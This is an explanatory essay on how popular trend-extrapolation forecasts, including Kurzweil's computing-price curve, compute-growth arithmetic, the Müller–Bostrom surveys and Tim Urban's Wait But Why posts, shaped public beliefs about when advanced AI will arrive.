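# How popular trend forecasts shaped beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive

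## How a trend line becomes a date for advanced AI

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Some forecasters name a date, while others spread probabilities over many dates. Such predictions go back to the 1950s, and Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, found that some of them rested on the predictor's feelings. Since the 1990s, a more persuasive kind of forecast has reached a wide public. Forecasters take a measured trend, such as the falling price of computing power, and extrapolate it, extending it past the last data point until it meets a level they associate with human-level machines. Ray Kurzweil used this method in his books, and Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used it with many refinements in *AI 2027*. In the years between, blogs, essays and charts carried dates for advanced AI to philanthropists,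 lawmakers and the general public.

The level of ability in question is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive work. More precise definitions differ. OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work" and Google DeepMind's definition to "most cognitive tasks". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats such company definitions as political instruments. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and scores AI systems on ten equally weighted cognitive abilities.

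The wording of a survey question can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' middle estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for "full automation of labor". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note this gap in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and people checked.

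### The arithmetic

Many of these forecasts start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation such as an addition or multiplication. Because the totals are enormous and grow by multiplication, forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. Going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP is an increase of two OOMs.

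Every forecast of this type has four parts: a measured quantity, the rate at which it grows, a threshold, and a claim about what happens when the quantity crosses the threshold. The first three are enough to produce a year:

arrival year = start year + (log₁₀ of threshold − log₁₀ of present level) ÷ growth in OOMs per year

The formula uses logarithms because a quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year gains the same number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) every year. Its growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so the time to reach a given level is the number of OOMs remaining divided by the number gained per year, just as travel time is distance divided by speed.

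Suppose the largest AI model of 2025 used 10²⁶ FLOP, and training compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year (slightly more than tripling). A forecaster who believes human-level AI needs 10³⁰ FLOP would expect it in 2033, because growing by four orders of magnitude takes eight years. A second forecaster who accepts the same data and growth rate but thinks it needs 10³² FLOP would expect it in 2037. Each wait is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so doubling the rate would halve the wait.

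| Threshold | 0.25 OOM a year | 0.5 OOM a year | 1 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 2041 | 2033 | 2029 |
| 10³² FLOP | 2049 | 2037 | 2031 |

Forecasters often get a faster rate by counting effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. A better algorithm gets more out of the same computation, so it works like extra hardware, and the two growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. If compute grows by 0.5 OOM a year and algorithms contribute another 0.5, effective compute grows by a full OOM a year and the first forecaster's date moves from 2033 to 2029. Compute growth can be estimated from chips and budgets, but the contribution of algorithms is harder to measure, particularly when companies keep their techniques secret.

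### How much of the date is measurement

The invented numbers are close to real ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such trends, estimates that xAI used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4. According to its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold, or 0.7 OOM, a year since 2020.

The two main sources of error are the measured growth rate and the choice of threshold. Even if the trend is sound, the date depends mostly on the threshold, which is a guess. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval for the growth rate of four to six times a year. A rise of four OOMs takes 6.6 years at the slow end and 5.1 at the fast end, a difference of about eighteen months. Raising the threshold by two OOMs, at the central growth rate, adds nearly three years, and two OOMs is a modest disagreement. A popular way to set the threshold is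 to estimate how much computation the human brain performs, and Sarma and colleagues point out that those estimates differ by orders of magnitude depending on what is measured.

Using a past growth rate also assumes that growth will continue at that pace. It might not, according to Epoch AI, because the top laboratories have been increasing their computing power faster than the world total has grown, which they can do only until they hold most of the world's computing power. After that, their growth depends on how fast the industry makes chips. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is now growing about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 OOM, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At 0.4 OOM a year, the four-OOM increase would take ten years, compared with fewer than six at the recent growth rate of training compute.

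The claim about what the threshold means is the hardest part to check. Armstrong and Sotala called forecasts that skip this step the "Moore's law hence AI" type, after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady pace. They distinguished progress by grind, which takes lots of work and money, from progress by insight, which needs a new idea. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Even video games, which take a lot of design work, come out not absurdly far from their announced dates. Nobody has a comparable method for predicting when someone will have a new idea. A compute forecast therefore holds only if its author has shown that AGI requires no new insights, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often hadn't shown this.

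Defenders of extrapolation reasonably reply that, within the current family of AI systems, performance has improved with compute along remarkably regular curves over many orders of magnitude, and that several separate trends can check one another. Forecasters can also measure ability directly instead of computation. This shortens the last step but does not remove it, since a system may score high on a set of tests and still lack general competence at human work. Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends as a highly robust signal and specific predicted dates as a weak one.

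Even if the threshold is correct, the date could refer to when a system first exists in a laboratory, when it spreads into ordinary workplaces, or when it changes the economy, which may happen only later. Sarma and colleagues note that electricity brought broad productivity gains to American manufacturing two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. Software, however, can spread much faster than wiring.

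### One year or a whole distribution

A forecaster who takes all this uncertainty seriously ends up with a probability distribution over dates, with some probability on next year, some on 2035, and some on the next century. Either the median or the mode can summarize it as a single date. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives advanced AI a 50% chance of having arrived. The mode is the single most likely date, and it can fall years before the median.

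In the table above, doubling the growth rate brings the 2033 date forward by four years, but halving it pushes the date back by eight. Dividing the growth rate by a given factor moves the date further than multiplying by the same factor, so the distribution of dates has a tall early peak and a long tail of later dates.

In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord (2026) examines the probabilities that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's distribution peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his middle 80% runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines a clever policymaker hearing this and concluding that the forecaster has no idea, and that such AI could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord reasonably thinks this is a better summary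 than "four years".

It is hard to choose between AGI forecasters by their calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance actually happen. Testing this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, but AGI is a single event, and people may well dispute whether it has arrived. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that existing systems already qualify. A forecaster with a good record on next year's test scores may not be as reliable about when AGI will arrive.

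Old predictions are a rough and discouraging substitute. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 of them. About a third of the expert predictions placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did a somewhat larger share of the non-expert ones. Predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. To compare the predictions, Armstrong had to reduce each to a single year, using the midpoint of any range, so the results are weak evidence of how well anyone judged their own uncertainty. The analysis also predates modern language models.

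### Why the single year travels

Research on how people hear predictions suggests several reasons why a single year spreads more widely than the probability distribution behind it. Speakers like to express uncertainty in words, but listeners prefer numbers and tend to take precise ones as a sign of expertise, according to Teigen's (2022) review, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions* reviews studies in which laypeople largely ignored or misread ranges such as confidence intervals, and often put an expert's uncertainty down to incompetence or self-interest. A graph of the whole distribution may not help much either, because people are poor at finding the central estimate on one, according to evidence cited in the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*.

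The wording of a forecast can also mislead readers. Teigen and Filkukova (2013), in *Can > Will*, found that people use "can" to describe extreme outcomes, which they nonetheless believe are probable. So "AGI could arrive by 2028" may describe the earliest dates in a forecast but sound like its central estimate. "Most likely year" is even more misleading, because that year only has to be more likely than any other single year, and its probability may be fairly small. A reader who notices only the word "likely" may take it to mean a probability of at least 50%, or at least 75%, the two readings that *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives as examples.

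None of this research concerned AI, and some of it points the other way. *Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe* notes that non-experts can use probabilities in weather forecasts when the format suits their decision. Teigen also describes a principle that speakers lose credibility when they give an exact figure for something nobody can calculate. Still, the preference for one number is easy to recognise in a reader's reply to Ord's essay, which said that most friends seemed to find "between 2030 and 2040" pathetically vague.

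Forecasts may be filtered before anyone hears them. In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, reported that Katja Grace, who runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers, worried that predictions of earlier dates are more likely to be published.

People gradually come to treat a forecast's mode, its most likely year, as a promise. The forecaster names that year because a story or headline needs one. People who repeat it leave out "most likely", then stop mentioning the tail of the distribution. Ord observes that most people take a named year as the moment when they may start complaining that nothing has happened, though an academic may hope they take it as a median. Confusing the mode with the median can also lead people to report a delay when the forecast hasn't changed, for example if a forecaster gives the mode, 2028, one year and the median, 2030, the next. Newspapers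 made this kind of mistake with *AI 2027*, as the AI Futures Project protested in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

### What would count as influence

A forecast can spread without changing anything. Four tests, each harder to pass than the last, help show how much influence it had.

A forecast's reach is the number of people who came across it, which sales and page views roughly measure. Citation is its use in a speech, a report or a bill, perhaps to support a position someone already held or to attack the forecast. Measuring a change of belief requires opinions from before and after, or a comparison with similar people who never saw the forecast. The last test is whether the forecast led to action that would not otherwise have happened, such as a grant, a law or a change of career.

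Evidence that a forecast changed what people did is rare, mostly because it requires knowing what they would have done without the forecast. Other people can also see the trend that a forecaster extrapolates. If a legislator reads an essay about rapid progress in AI and then proposes a bill, the progress itself may explain both the essay and the bill. Readers who finish a long argument about AGI were also probably already somewhat inclined to believe it.

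Decision-makers weigh a forecast together with their values, budgets and tolerance for risk, so two people who accept the same date can act quite differently. Sarma and colleagues add that decision-makers have historically made too little use of forecasts. But they also describe wargames in 2024 in which participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought remained. This is decent evidence that timelines can shape recommendations, at least in an exercise where participants don't have to live with the consequences.

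Forecasts can also help to bring about what they predict. Chip makers planned their research around Moore's law, and Gordon Moore came to call it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". In AI, the firms that invest most are often the ones that announce the earliest dates, so it is hard to tell whether the dates led to the spending or the reverse. The most convincing evidence that a forecast influenced a decision would be documents from before the decision: a draft budget or bill that predates the forecast, and a later revision that gives the forecast as its reason. Such documents are usually private, and people's later recollections of why they acted are weaker evidence.

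## Ray Kurzweil's forecasts from the falling price of computing

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor who built the first scanner that could read print in any typeface. Few people have done more to popularise the idea that a trend line can predict when advanced AI will arrive. Since *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he has predicted that a computer will match human intelligence by 2029. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) added the date 2045 for what he calls the Singularity, a period of technological change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

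The roboticist Hans Moravec had published an earlier version of the argument in *Mind Children* (1988). He estimated how much computation the retina performs, scaled the figure up to the whole brain, and got about 10¹³ operations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that level by 2030.

### The curve

Kurzweil tracks price-performance, the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum buys after adjusting for inflation. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted it on a logarithmic scale for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Price-performance had kept rising through five successive technologies, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and engineers had found a new technology each time the current one approached its limits. Kurzweil therefore expected computing to keep getting cheaper after Moore's law ended, which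 he thought would happen by 2019.

Kurzweil's line bent upwards. Before 1950 the doubling time was three years, but it fell to two years in the 1950s and early 1960s and to one year by 2001. He called this double exponential growth and derived it in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book.

Let W stand for knowledge of how to build computers, and V for the computing speed that a unit of money buys. Speed is proportional to knowledge (V = c₁W). People also gain knowledge at a rate proportional to speed (dW/dt = c₂V), because they use today's computers to design the next ones. Together these assumptions give ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then lets the resources that go into computing, N, grow exponentially as well (N = c₃e^(c₄t)). Knowledge now grows at the rate dW/dt = c₂NV, and the solution has one exponential inside another:

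W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃ ÷ c₄) e^(c₄t)]

The algebra is correct, but it assumes that improvements do not get harder to find. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay for the 2005 book's twentieth anniversary, objects that the first steps are usually the easiest. Progress keeps accelerating only if capabilities grow faster than the difficulties.

The curve that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century data was

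log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. For the threshold he used the brain, which he put at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, enough to reproduce what each brain region does. S reaches that level in about 2023. A detailed simulation of every neuron would need about 10¹⁹, which he got by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections each, 10² signals a second and 10³ calculations per signal.

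### From the curve to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil accepted that cheap hardware was not enough, and the years between 2023 and 2029 leave time for the software. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs how he expected people to write it. In his account, brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, and researchers were quickly turning the scans into working models. He expected that by the end of the 2020s they would understand the brain well enough to build a machine that passes the Turing test, in which judges hold text conversations with a computer and a person and try to tell them apart. Kurzweil expects AGI at the same time, which he defines as a computer that can do anything a human can.

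Kurzweil used the same curve to date the Singularity to 2045. He counted the human race as ten billion brains, each performing 10¹⁶ calculations per second, for a total of 10²⁶. He projected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computers, so each year's new machines would match the computing capacity of the whole human race. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's new machines would match the capacity of a billion human races.

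AI Impacts could not see why computing power equal to a billion human races should be the turning point when the equivalent of one was not. The group also noted that Kurzweil said software would improve quickly but never measured its progress in years, so he did not show that the software would be ready when the hardware was.

### The shrinking brain

Kurzweil has kept the date 2029 since 1999, but he has changed the estimate of the brain's computing speed behind it. His early figure, which he also gave in Edge's *The Singularity*, was 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶. By 2024 he was using 10¹⁴, as a retired programmer noted in a blog review, *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024). While promoting his new book on the radio, in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said he had figured on "about a trillion calculations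 per second", or 10¹².

Kurzweil's radio figure of a trillion calculations per second is a hundred times smaller than the one in the book he was promoting and ten thousand times smaller than the one from 2005. He may have meant a trillion per dollar, since in the same answer he said that current hardware manages 135 billion, which is a per-dollar figure. At that price, $1,000 buys 1.35 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second. If a brain needed only a trillion, hardware to match it would have been affordable for years, and he would hardly have called the trend on track for 2029. A trillion per dollar is about three doublings above 135 billion, which would put it around 2027. This fits his date much better, although it implies 10¹⁵ for $1,000, which is not his brain estimate in any of the books.

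To show how much the choice matters, the table gives the year when $1,000 buys each amount of computation, first on the 2005 curve and then at the pace Kurzweil reported in 2024, a doubling about every sixteen months.

| Brain estimate (calculations per second) | On the 2005 curve | From 2023 prices, doubling every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² (radio interview, taken literally) | 2010 | 2014 |
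| 10¹⁴ (2024 book) | 2017 | 2022 |
| 10¹⁶ (2005 book) | 2023 | 2031 |
| 10¹⁹ (2005 book, every neuron in detail) | 2032 | 2045 |

Replacing 10¹⁶ with the radio figure of a trillion brings the date forward by thirteen years on the 2005 curve, or by seventeen or eighteen at the slower pace. Replacing the 2024 book's 10¹⁴ with a trillion brings it forward by seven to nine years.

Kurzweil has long argued that such errors hardly matter. When a fellow speaker suggested in 2000 that the brain might be far more intricate than he thought, he replied that being wrong by a factor of a thousand would delay his forecast by nine years, and being wrong by a factor of a billion would delay it by twenty-six. His argument works if growth keeps accelerating. With a steady doubling every sixteen months, the same errors would cause delays of thirteen and forty years.

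Growth in computing per dollar did not keep accelerating. According to the 2005 formula, a dollar should have bought about 220,000 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. Kurzweil counts a gain of 11,200 times, which leaves $1,000 buying about 10¹⁴ calculations per second, about a hundredth of the forecast. Even that figure relies on an estimated price for a Google chip that customers can rent but not buy. Kurzweil had stressed in 2001 that his data did not make a straight line, but on Science Friday he called it "an absolutely straight line".

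In 2005, Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy brain-level computing by 2023, and by his current figures it did. But the hardware fell short of his original threshold by a factor of about a hundred, and the forecast came true only because he had cut his estimate of the computing needed to match the brain by about the same factor. The lower estimate may be better, but nobody knows how closely a machine must copy the brain. The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg* raises the possibility that it would have to reproduce the chemistry inside neurons as well as the connections between them. If a forecaster can choose the threshold after seeing the data, the forecast is unlikely to fail.

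A lower estimate of the brain's computing power does much less to support Kurzweil's forecast of a Singularity in 2045. At the current pace, $1,000 will not buy 10²⁶ calculations per second until about 2076. He has kept the date but no longer bases it on the old calculation. He now describes the Singularity as the merger of people with AI, through brain interfaces that connect them to the cloud and expand their intelligence millions of times.

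### Grading the predictions

Kurzweil's admirers often defend his major forecasts by citing his record on smaller ones. His 1999 book made many predictions for 2009, and he was the first to grade them. In January 2010 he counted 108, of which he called 89 entirely correct and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years, for a total of 94%. He later expanded the list to 147 and reported that 86% were correct, including 78% that were correct to the year. He was still quoting these figures in an interview with Lev-Ram (2017), *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn’t Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job*. When Lev-Ram asked for a prediction that had failed, he named self-driving cars by 2009, but added that it was "not completely wrong".

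In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie examined individual claims and Kurzweil's defences of them, without giving a rival score. Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009 and insisted that they were. According to a 2008 market survey, they would make up only a quarter of the memory market, and about 6% of the rest of the chip market, by 2015. Kurzweil had also predicted that people would commonly use translation software on the phone, and cited as evidence some apps that appeared at the end of 2009.

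Volunteers from LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, made a more independent assessment of Kurzweil's forecasts. In late 2012 they judged 172 claims about 2009 and found 42% true, 46% false and the rest too vague to call. In 2020 they graded 105 claims about 2019, also from the 1999 book, and found 24% true and 67% false. *Halfway to the Singularity*, which recounts both exercises, adds that many claims that had failed in 2012 had come true by 2020, which suggests that Kurzweil was often right about the direction of change but expected it too early.

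The lowest score, 7%, comes from a blogger who checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited that list in support of the 86% figure. The same blogger gave the futurists Michio Kaku and Patrick Dixon 3% and 10%, so by this standard Kurzweil was about average for the profession.

These scores differ mostly because the graders treated vague words and partial successes differently, and partly because they used different lists. If "common" can mean that a product exists somewhere, most predictions about products come true. Many of Kurzweil's predictions also combine several claims. He correctly predicted that computers would be lighter and thinner by 2009, but he also predicted that they would commonly be embedded in rings and earrings and that people would typically carry at least a dozen, linked in a network. If each part of a four-part prediction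 has an independent 80% chance of being right, grading the parts separately gives an average score of about 80%, while requiring all four to be right gives about 41%.

A smaller trial on LessWrong had much the same result. One member drew ten of the book's 63 paragraphs of predictions for 2009 at random and judged five at least weakly true. Another member assessed the same ten, counting a paragraph as correct only if every part was basically right, and put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10 to 20%.

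For specific claims made ten years ahead, 42% may be quite good, since a detailed prediction can fail in many more ways than it can succeed. The fall to 24% at twenty years gives less reason to trust a date he set thirty years ahead. Most of the graded claims concern consumer products, schools and the economy, so they test Kurzweil's general judgement much more than his calculations about the brain.

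### Admirers, employers and people who stopped reading

The 1999 book was a best-seller, and the magazine profile *Kurzweil's law* (2001) credited it with reviving a dormant debate about machine intelligence. Kurzweil also presented his doubling times to a wider public in *Scientific American*. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, traced his fears about robotics and nanotechnology to a 1998 meeting with Kurzweil. Joy then wrote a famous essay for *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which argued for giving up some lines of research. The two men often appeared together afterwards, with Joy as the pessimist and Kurzweil as the optimist. They agreed about what was feasible but disagreed about what to do, so people could accept Kurzweil's forecast without sharing his optimism.

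Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, is the clearest example of a reader who acted on similar beliefs. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had convinced him, around 2001, that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. Legg was speaking two decades later and might have gone into AI research anyway, but his account is still better evidence of the book's influence than sales figures.

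In 2008 Kurzweil and Diamandis founded Singularity University, which taught executives and graduates about exponential technologies. IEEE Spectrum reported that the university's 2010 fees were $15,000 for nine days and $25,000 for ten weeks. Google hired Kurzweil in 2012 to work on machine learning and language, and his later title was "AI Visionary". The job added authority to his forecast dates, and at least one headline attributed them to "a Google exec". Kurzweil had spent decades building systems that recognise text and speech, so his hiring is not evidence that Google believed the dates.

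The argument continued to reach new readers. The blogger Tim Urban retold it online in 2015, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, reviewed Kurzweil's 2024 book for an audience interested in policy.

Other readers concluded that the whole subject was nonsense. One LessWrong member wrote that Kurzweil's books and public persona were among the main reasons they didn't take the Singularity seriously for a long time, until a blog presented the ideas more sensibly. Another recalled finding the Singularity in something like Wikipedia's list of pseudosciences and dismissing it after seeing an article full of Kurzweil quotations and exponential graphs, though they still believed that AI was achievable and would have profound effects. Both later changed their minds. People whom Kurzweil put off for good are unlikely to have commented on the forum, so these accounts can't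 be used to estimate how common the reaction was.

### The 2029 date in late 2026

Kurzweil's date once seemed extremely early. He said on Science Friday that experts at a Stanford conference had expected human-level AI to take a hundred years on average. A 2018 survey he cites put it around 2060. By May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2029, and it later got as early as 2026. Honigmann wrote in a *Spectator* review of the 2024 book that Kurzweil now looked conservative compared with much of Silicon Valley. As of 2026, Kurzweil's date falls between Kokotajlo's most likely year and median, though Kokotajlo is forecasting something harder than passing a Turing test.

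Kurzweil's prediction has three years left. He has a $20,000 bet with the software pioneer Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass a Turing test by 2029, under rules much stricter than usual. Machines have already passed easier versions. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

Kurzweil deserves particular credit for judging that processing power was what mattered for achieving human intelligence. According to a review published by ICNS, his teacher Marvin Minsky thought that a 1990 computer already had enough power and lacked only the right program. Researchers had known about neural networks since the 1950s, but large ones became practical only when computing was cheap enough to train them, which supports Kurzweil's view much more than Minsky's.

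Kurzweil's method has held up less well. He expected engineers to create the software by reverse-engineering the brain, but they created it by training networks on huge amounts of text. He also tracked how much computing $1,000 could buy, which turned out to be the wrong measure. A machine that performs 10¹⁴ calculations per second would need about 160,000 years to train Grok 4. Companies reached that scale by buying vast numbers of chips. A doubling of price-performance every sixteen months adds 0.23 orders of magnitude a year, only a third of the recent growth in training compute. Most of the rest came from larger budgets and longer training runs, which a chart of calculations per dollar leaves out. Later forecasters who based their estimates on the brain tried to correct this by estimating the cost of training such a system as well as running it.

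Today's forecasters' agreement with Kurzweil is also weaker support than it looks, because not all of them are independent of him. Legg, for example, formed his expectations partly by reading Kurzweil. Anyone who trusts 2029 because of the price curve also has the same reason to follow the curve further, which would move the Singularity from 2045 to the 2070s.

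## Superintelligence and the Wait But Why posts, 2014 to 2016

Two authors introduced a much wider audience to the idea of advanced AI within a few months of each other. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. In January 2015, Tim Urban retold much of the argument in two long illustrated posts on his blog, Wait But Why, and added Kurzweil's curve, which Bostrom had deliberately left out.

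### Dates from a questionnaire

Bostrom began with economic growth, citing the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years in hunter-gatherer times, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. But Bostrom put little weight on the pattern and wrote that his case "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises". He was also wary of dates, noting that since the 1940s people had often expected human-level machines in about twenty years, and that the expected date had moved a year later with each passing year. A date twenty years away is near enough to attract attention, and the forecaster may be close to retirement by then, which limits the embarrassment of being wrong.

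Bostrom turned to surveys of experts for dates, including one he ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013 (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and how soon superintelligence would follow. The table gives each group's median answers.

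| Group | Replies | 50% chance of human-level AI | Superintelligence within 2 years of that | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

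The NZ Herald called the book's combined survey results the research community's "best predictions", but the pooled date of 2040 hardly deserves that description. Two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted. The AGI enthusiasts alone supplied 42% of all replies, and no other group had a median before 2048. Some respondents also named years centuries away, which pushed the average date for a 50% chance to 2081, four decades after the median.

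Bostrom concluded from the surveys that human-level AI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, but that it could come considerably sooner or much later. He thought an intelligence explosion would deserve the utmost seriousness even if its probability were only moderately small. This argument rests on how much humanity could lose, so it can still hold if the date is wrong by several decades. It fails if the probability is close to zero, or if nobody can do useful work on the problem in advance.

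Critics pressed both points. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) describes a debate at which the roboticist Rodney Brooks told the writer Sam Harris, who shared Bostrom's concern, "This is something you have made up." Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that existing systems were too limited for the worry to make sense and that AI scientists regarded it as "very much a fringe argument". The survey gives some reason to doubt that AI scientists saw it that way. The most-cited authors in the survey gave an existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%, although only 29 of them replied, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to do so.

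### A line about to turn upwards

Urban's first post opened with a stick figure standing on a graph of human progress, just to the left of the point where the line shoots upwards. The next drawing removed everything to the figure's right, leaving only the flat line behind it. The two pictures quickly show why people might fail to see rapid change coming, but in drawing them Urban also assumed that the turn comes next. An ordinary exponential curve has no corner, and the place where it appears to bend depends on the scale of the axes. A chart of world output in Bostrom's book, for example, looks like a right angle over many thousands of years and still looks like one when he zooms in on the last 10,000.

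Urban explained the upward turn with Kurzweil's claim that progress speeds up because more advanced societies improve faster. Urban's summary in the first post, which Gizmodo Australia republished, was that the years from 2000 to 2014 had brought as much progress as the whole twentieth century, and that the next seven would bring as much again. He also proposed a comic unit of progress, the amount that would make a time traveller die of shock. Neither he nor Kurzweil had a way to measure progress in general. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, Luke Muehlhauser (2015) pointed out that the acceleration was heavily disputed and that several writers thought innovation had slowed outside information technology. Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on AI safety, agreed with most of what Urban wrote.

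Urban forecast that $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a human brain by 2025. He used Kurzweil's 2005 estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations per second for the brain, and reckoned that $1,000 bought a billionth of that in 1995, a millionth in 2005 and a thousandth in 2015. Continuing this trend requires the computing power that $1,000 buys to double every year. But in the same passage he described Moore's law as a doubling about every two years, and at that pace $1,000 would not buy the full amount until 2035. The prices and sixteen-month doubling time that Kurzweil reported in 2024 imply that $1,000 would have bought only about 4% of the brain estimate in 2025.

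Urban admitted that nobody knew how to turn computing power into intelligence. He described three approaches: copying the brain, imitating evolution, and having computers do the research themselves. He wrote that "at some point, one of them will work". He also repeated an optimistic estimate that scientists could reverse-engineer the brain by 2030. Muehlhauser suspected that "approximately zero neuroscientists" believed this. He added that a machine might not need to match the brain's computing power if its design were efficient enough, which would make the threshold on Urban's graph wrong.

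Urban's first post gave only the survey's pooled median, 2040, and his second added the 10% and 90% dates, 2022 and 2075. In both, he applied the dates to AGI, which he defined as a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Müller and Bostrom had asked about machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person, which is an easier standard to meet.

He then worked out a date for superintelligence. The pooled respondents gave it a 10% chance of following AGI within two years and a 75% chance within thirty, so he guessed that they would have given it a 50% chance within twenty. Adding twenty years to their AGI date of 2040 gave him 2060. The most-cited authors gave a 50% chance within thirty years, and adding that to their AGI date of 2050 gives 2080. The choice of respondents therefore moves the date by twenty years, although neither sum is good statistics,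 because the median of a total is not generally the total of the medians. Muehlhauser recommended using the most-cited group, though he thought the ten-year difference in AGI dates was small.

Urban used these results to make Kurzweil seem less extreme, writing that Kurzweil's dates were a bit more ambitious than the median respondent's, "but not by that much". The respondents did not necessarily accept Kurzweil's reasoning, since only 37% of them chose faster hardware as one of the approaches likely to contribute most, while 48% chose cognitive science.

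In the most dramatic passage of the posts, Urban imagined a machine that reaches the level of a four-year-old, unifies physics within an hour, and ninety minutes later is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human. He presented this as something that "could happen", and his second post reported that the median respondent gave only a 10% chance to a transition to superintelligence within two years. He also fairly described the views of people who thought AGI was close, people who thought it was far off, and Bostrom's camp, who thought neither side had grounds for certainty. But readers are more likely to remember the scenario than these qualifications.

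### Readers and converts

Urban's first post had been shared 22,000 times on social media when the second appeared less than a week later. Y Combinator (2018), a company that funds start-ups, said people had read his posts on AI, Elon Musk and the Fermi paradox millions of times, but gave no figure for the AI posts alone. Muehlhauser thought the two posts were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject since Kurzweil's 2005 book.

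One reader's blog post, Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016), expected such AI "within a few decades" and called the likely outcomes "startlingly binary: extinction or immortality". It left out Bostrom's uncertainty about the date and the survey's 17% average probability of a more or less neutral outcome. A reader on Product Hunt, a site for launching new products, wrote that Urban's *The AI Revolution* had turned their view of the future inside out, and then made a shortened version of the 23,532-word essay. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, has included the essay in its audio series of core readings, so newcomers to the field still encounter it.

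Muehlhauser certainly saw Urban's readers as potential recruits, since he ended his reply with a job advertisement for gifted mathematicians and computer scientists. It is much harder to show how many people changed careers because of either work. Testimony has the same limits here as it did for Kurzweil's readers, and the influences are hard to separate because Bostrom's book, Urban's posts and public warnings from Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Musk all appeared within about a year. Even a jump in job applications after January 2015 would be ambiguous, because Musk announced a large gift to AI safety research that month.
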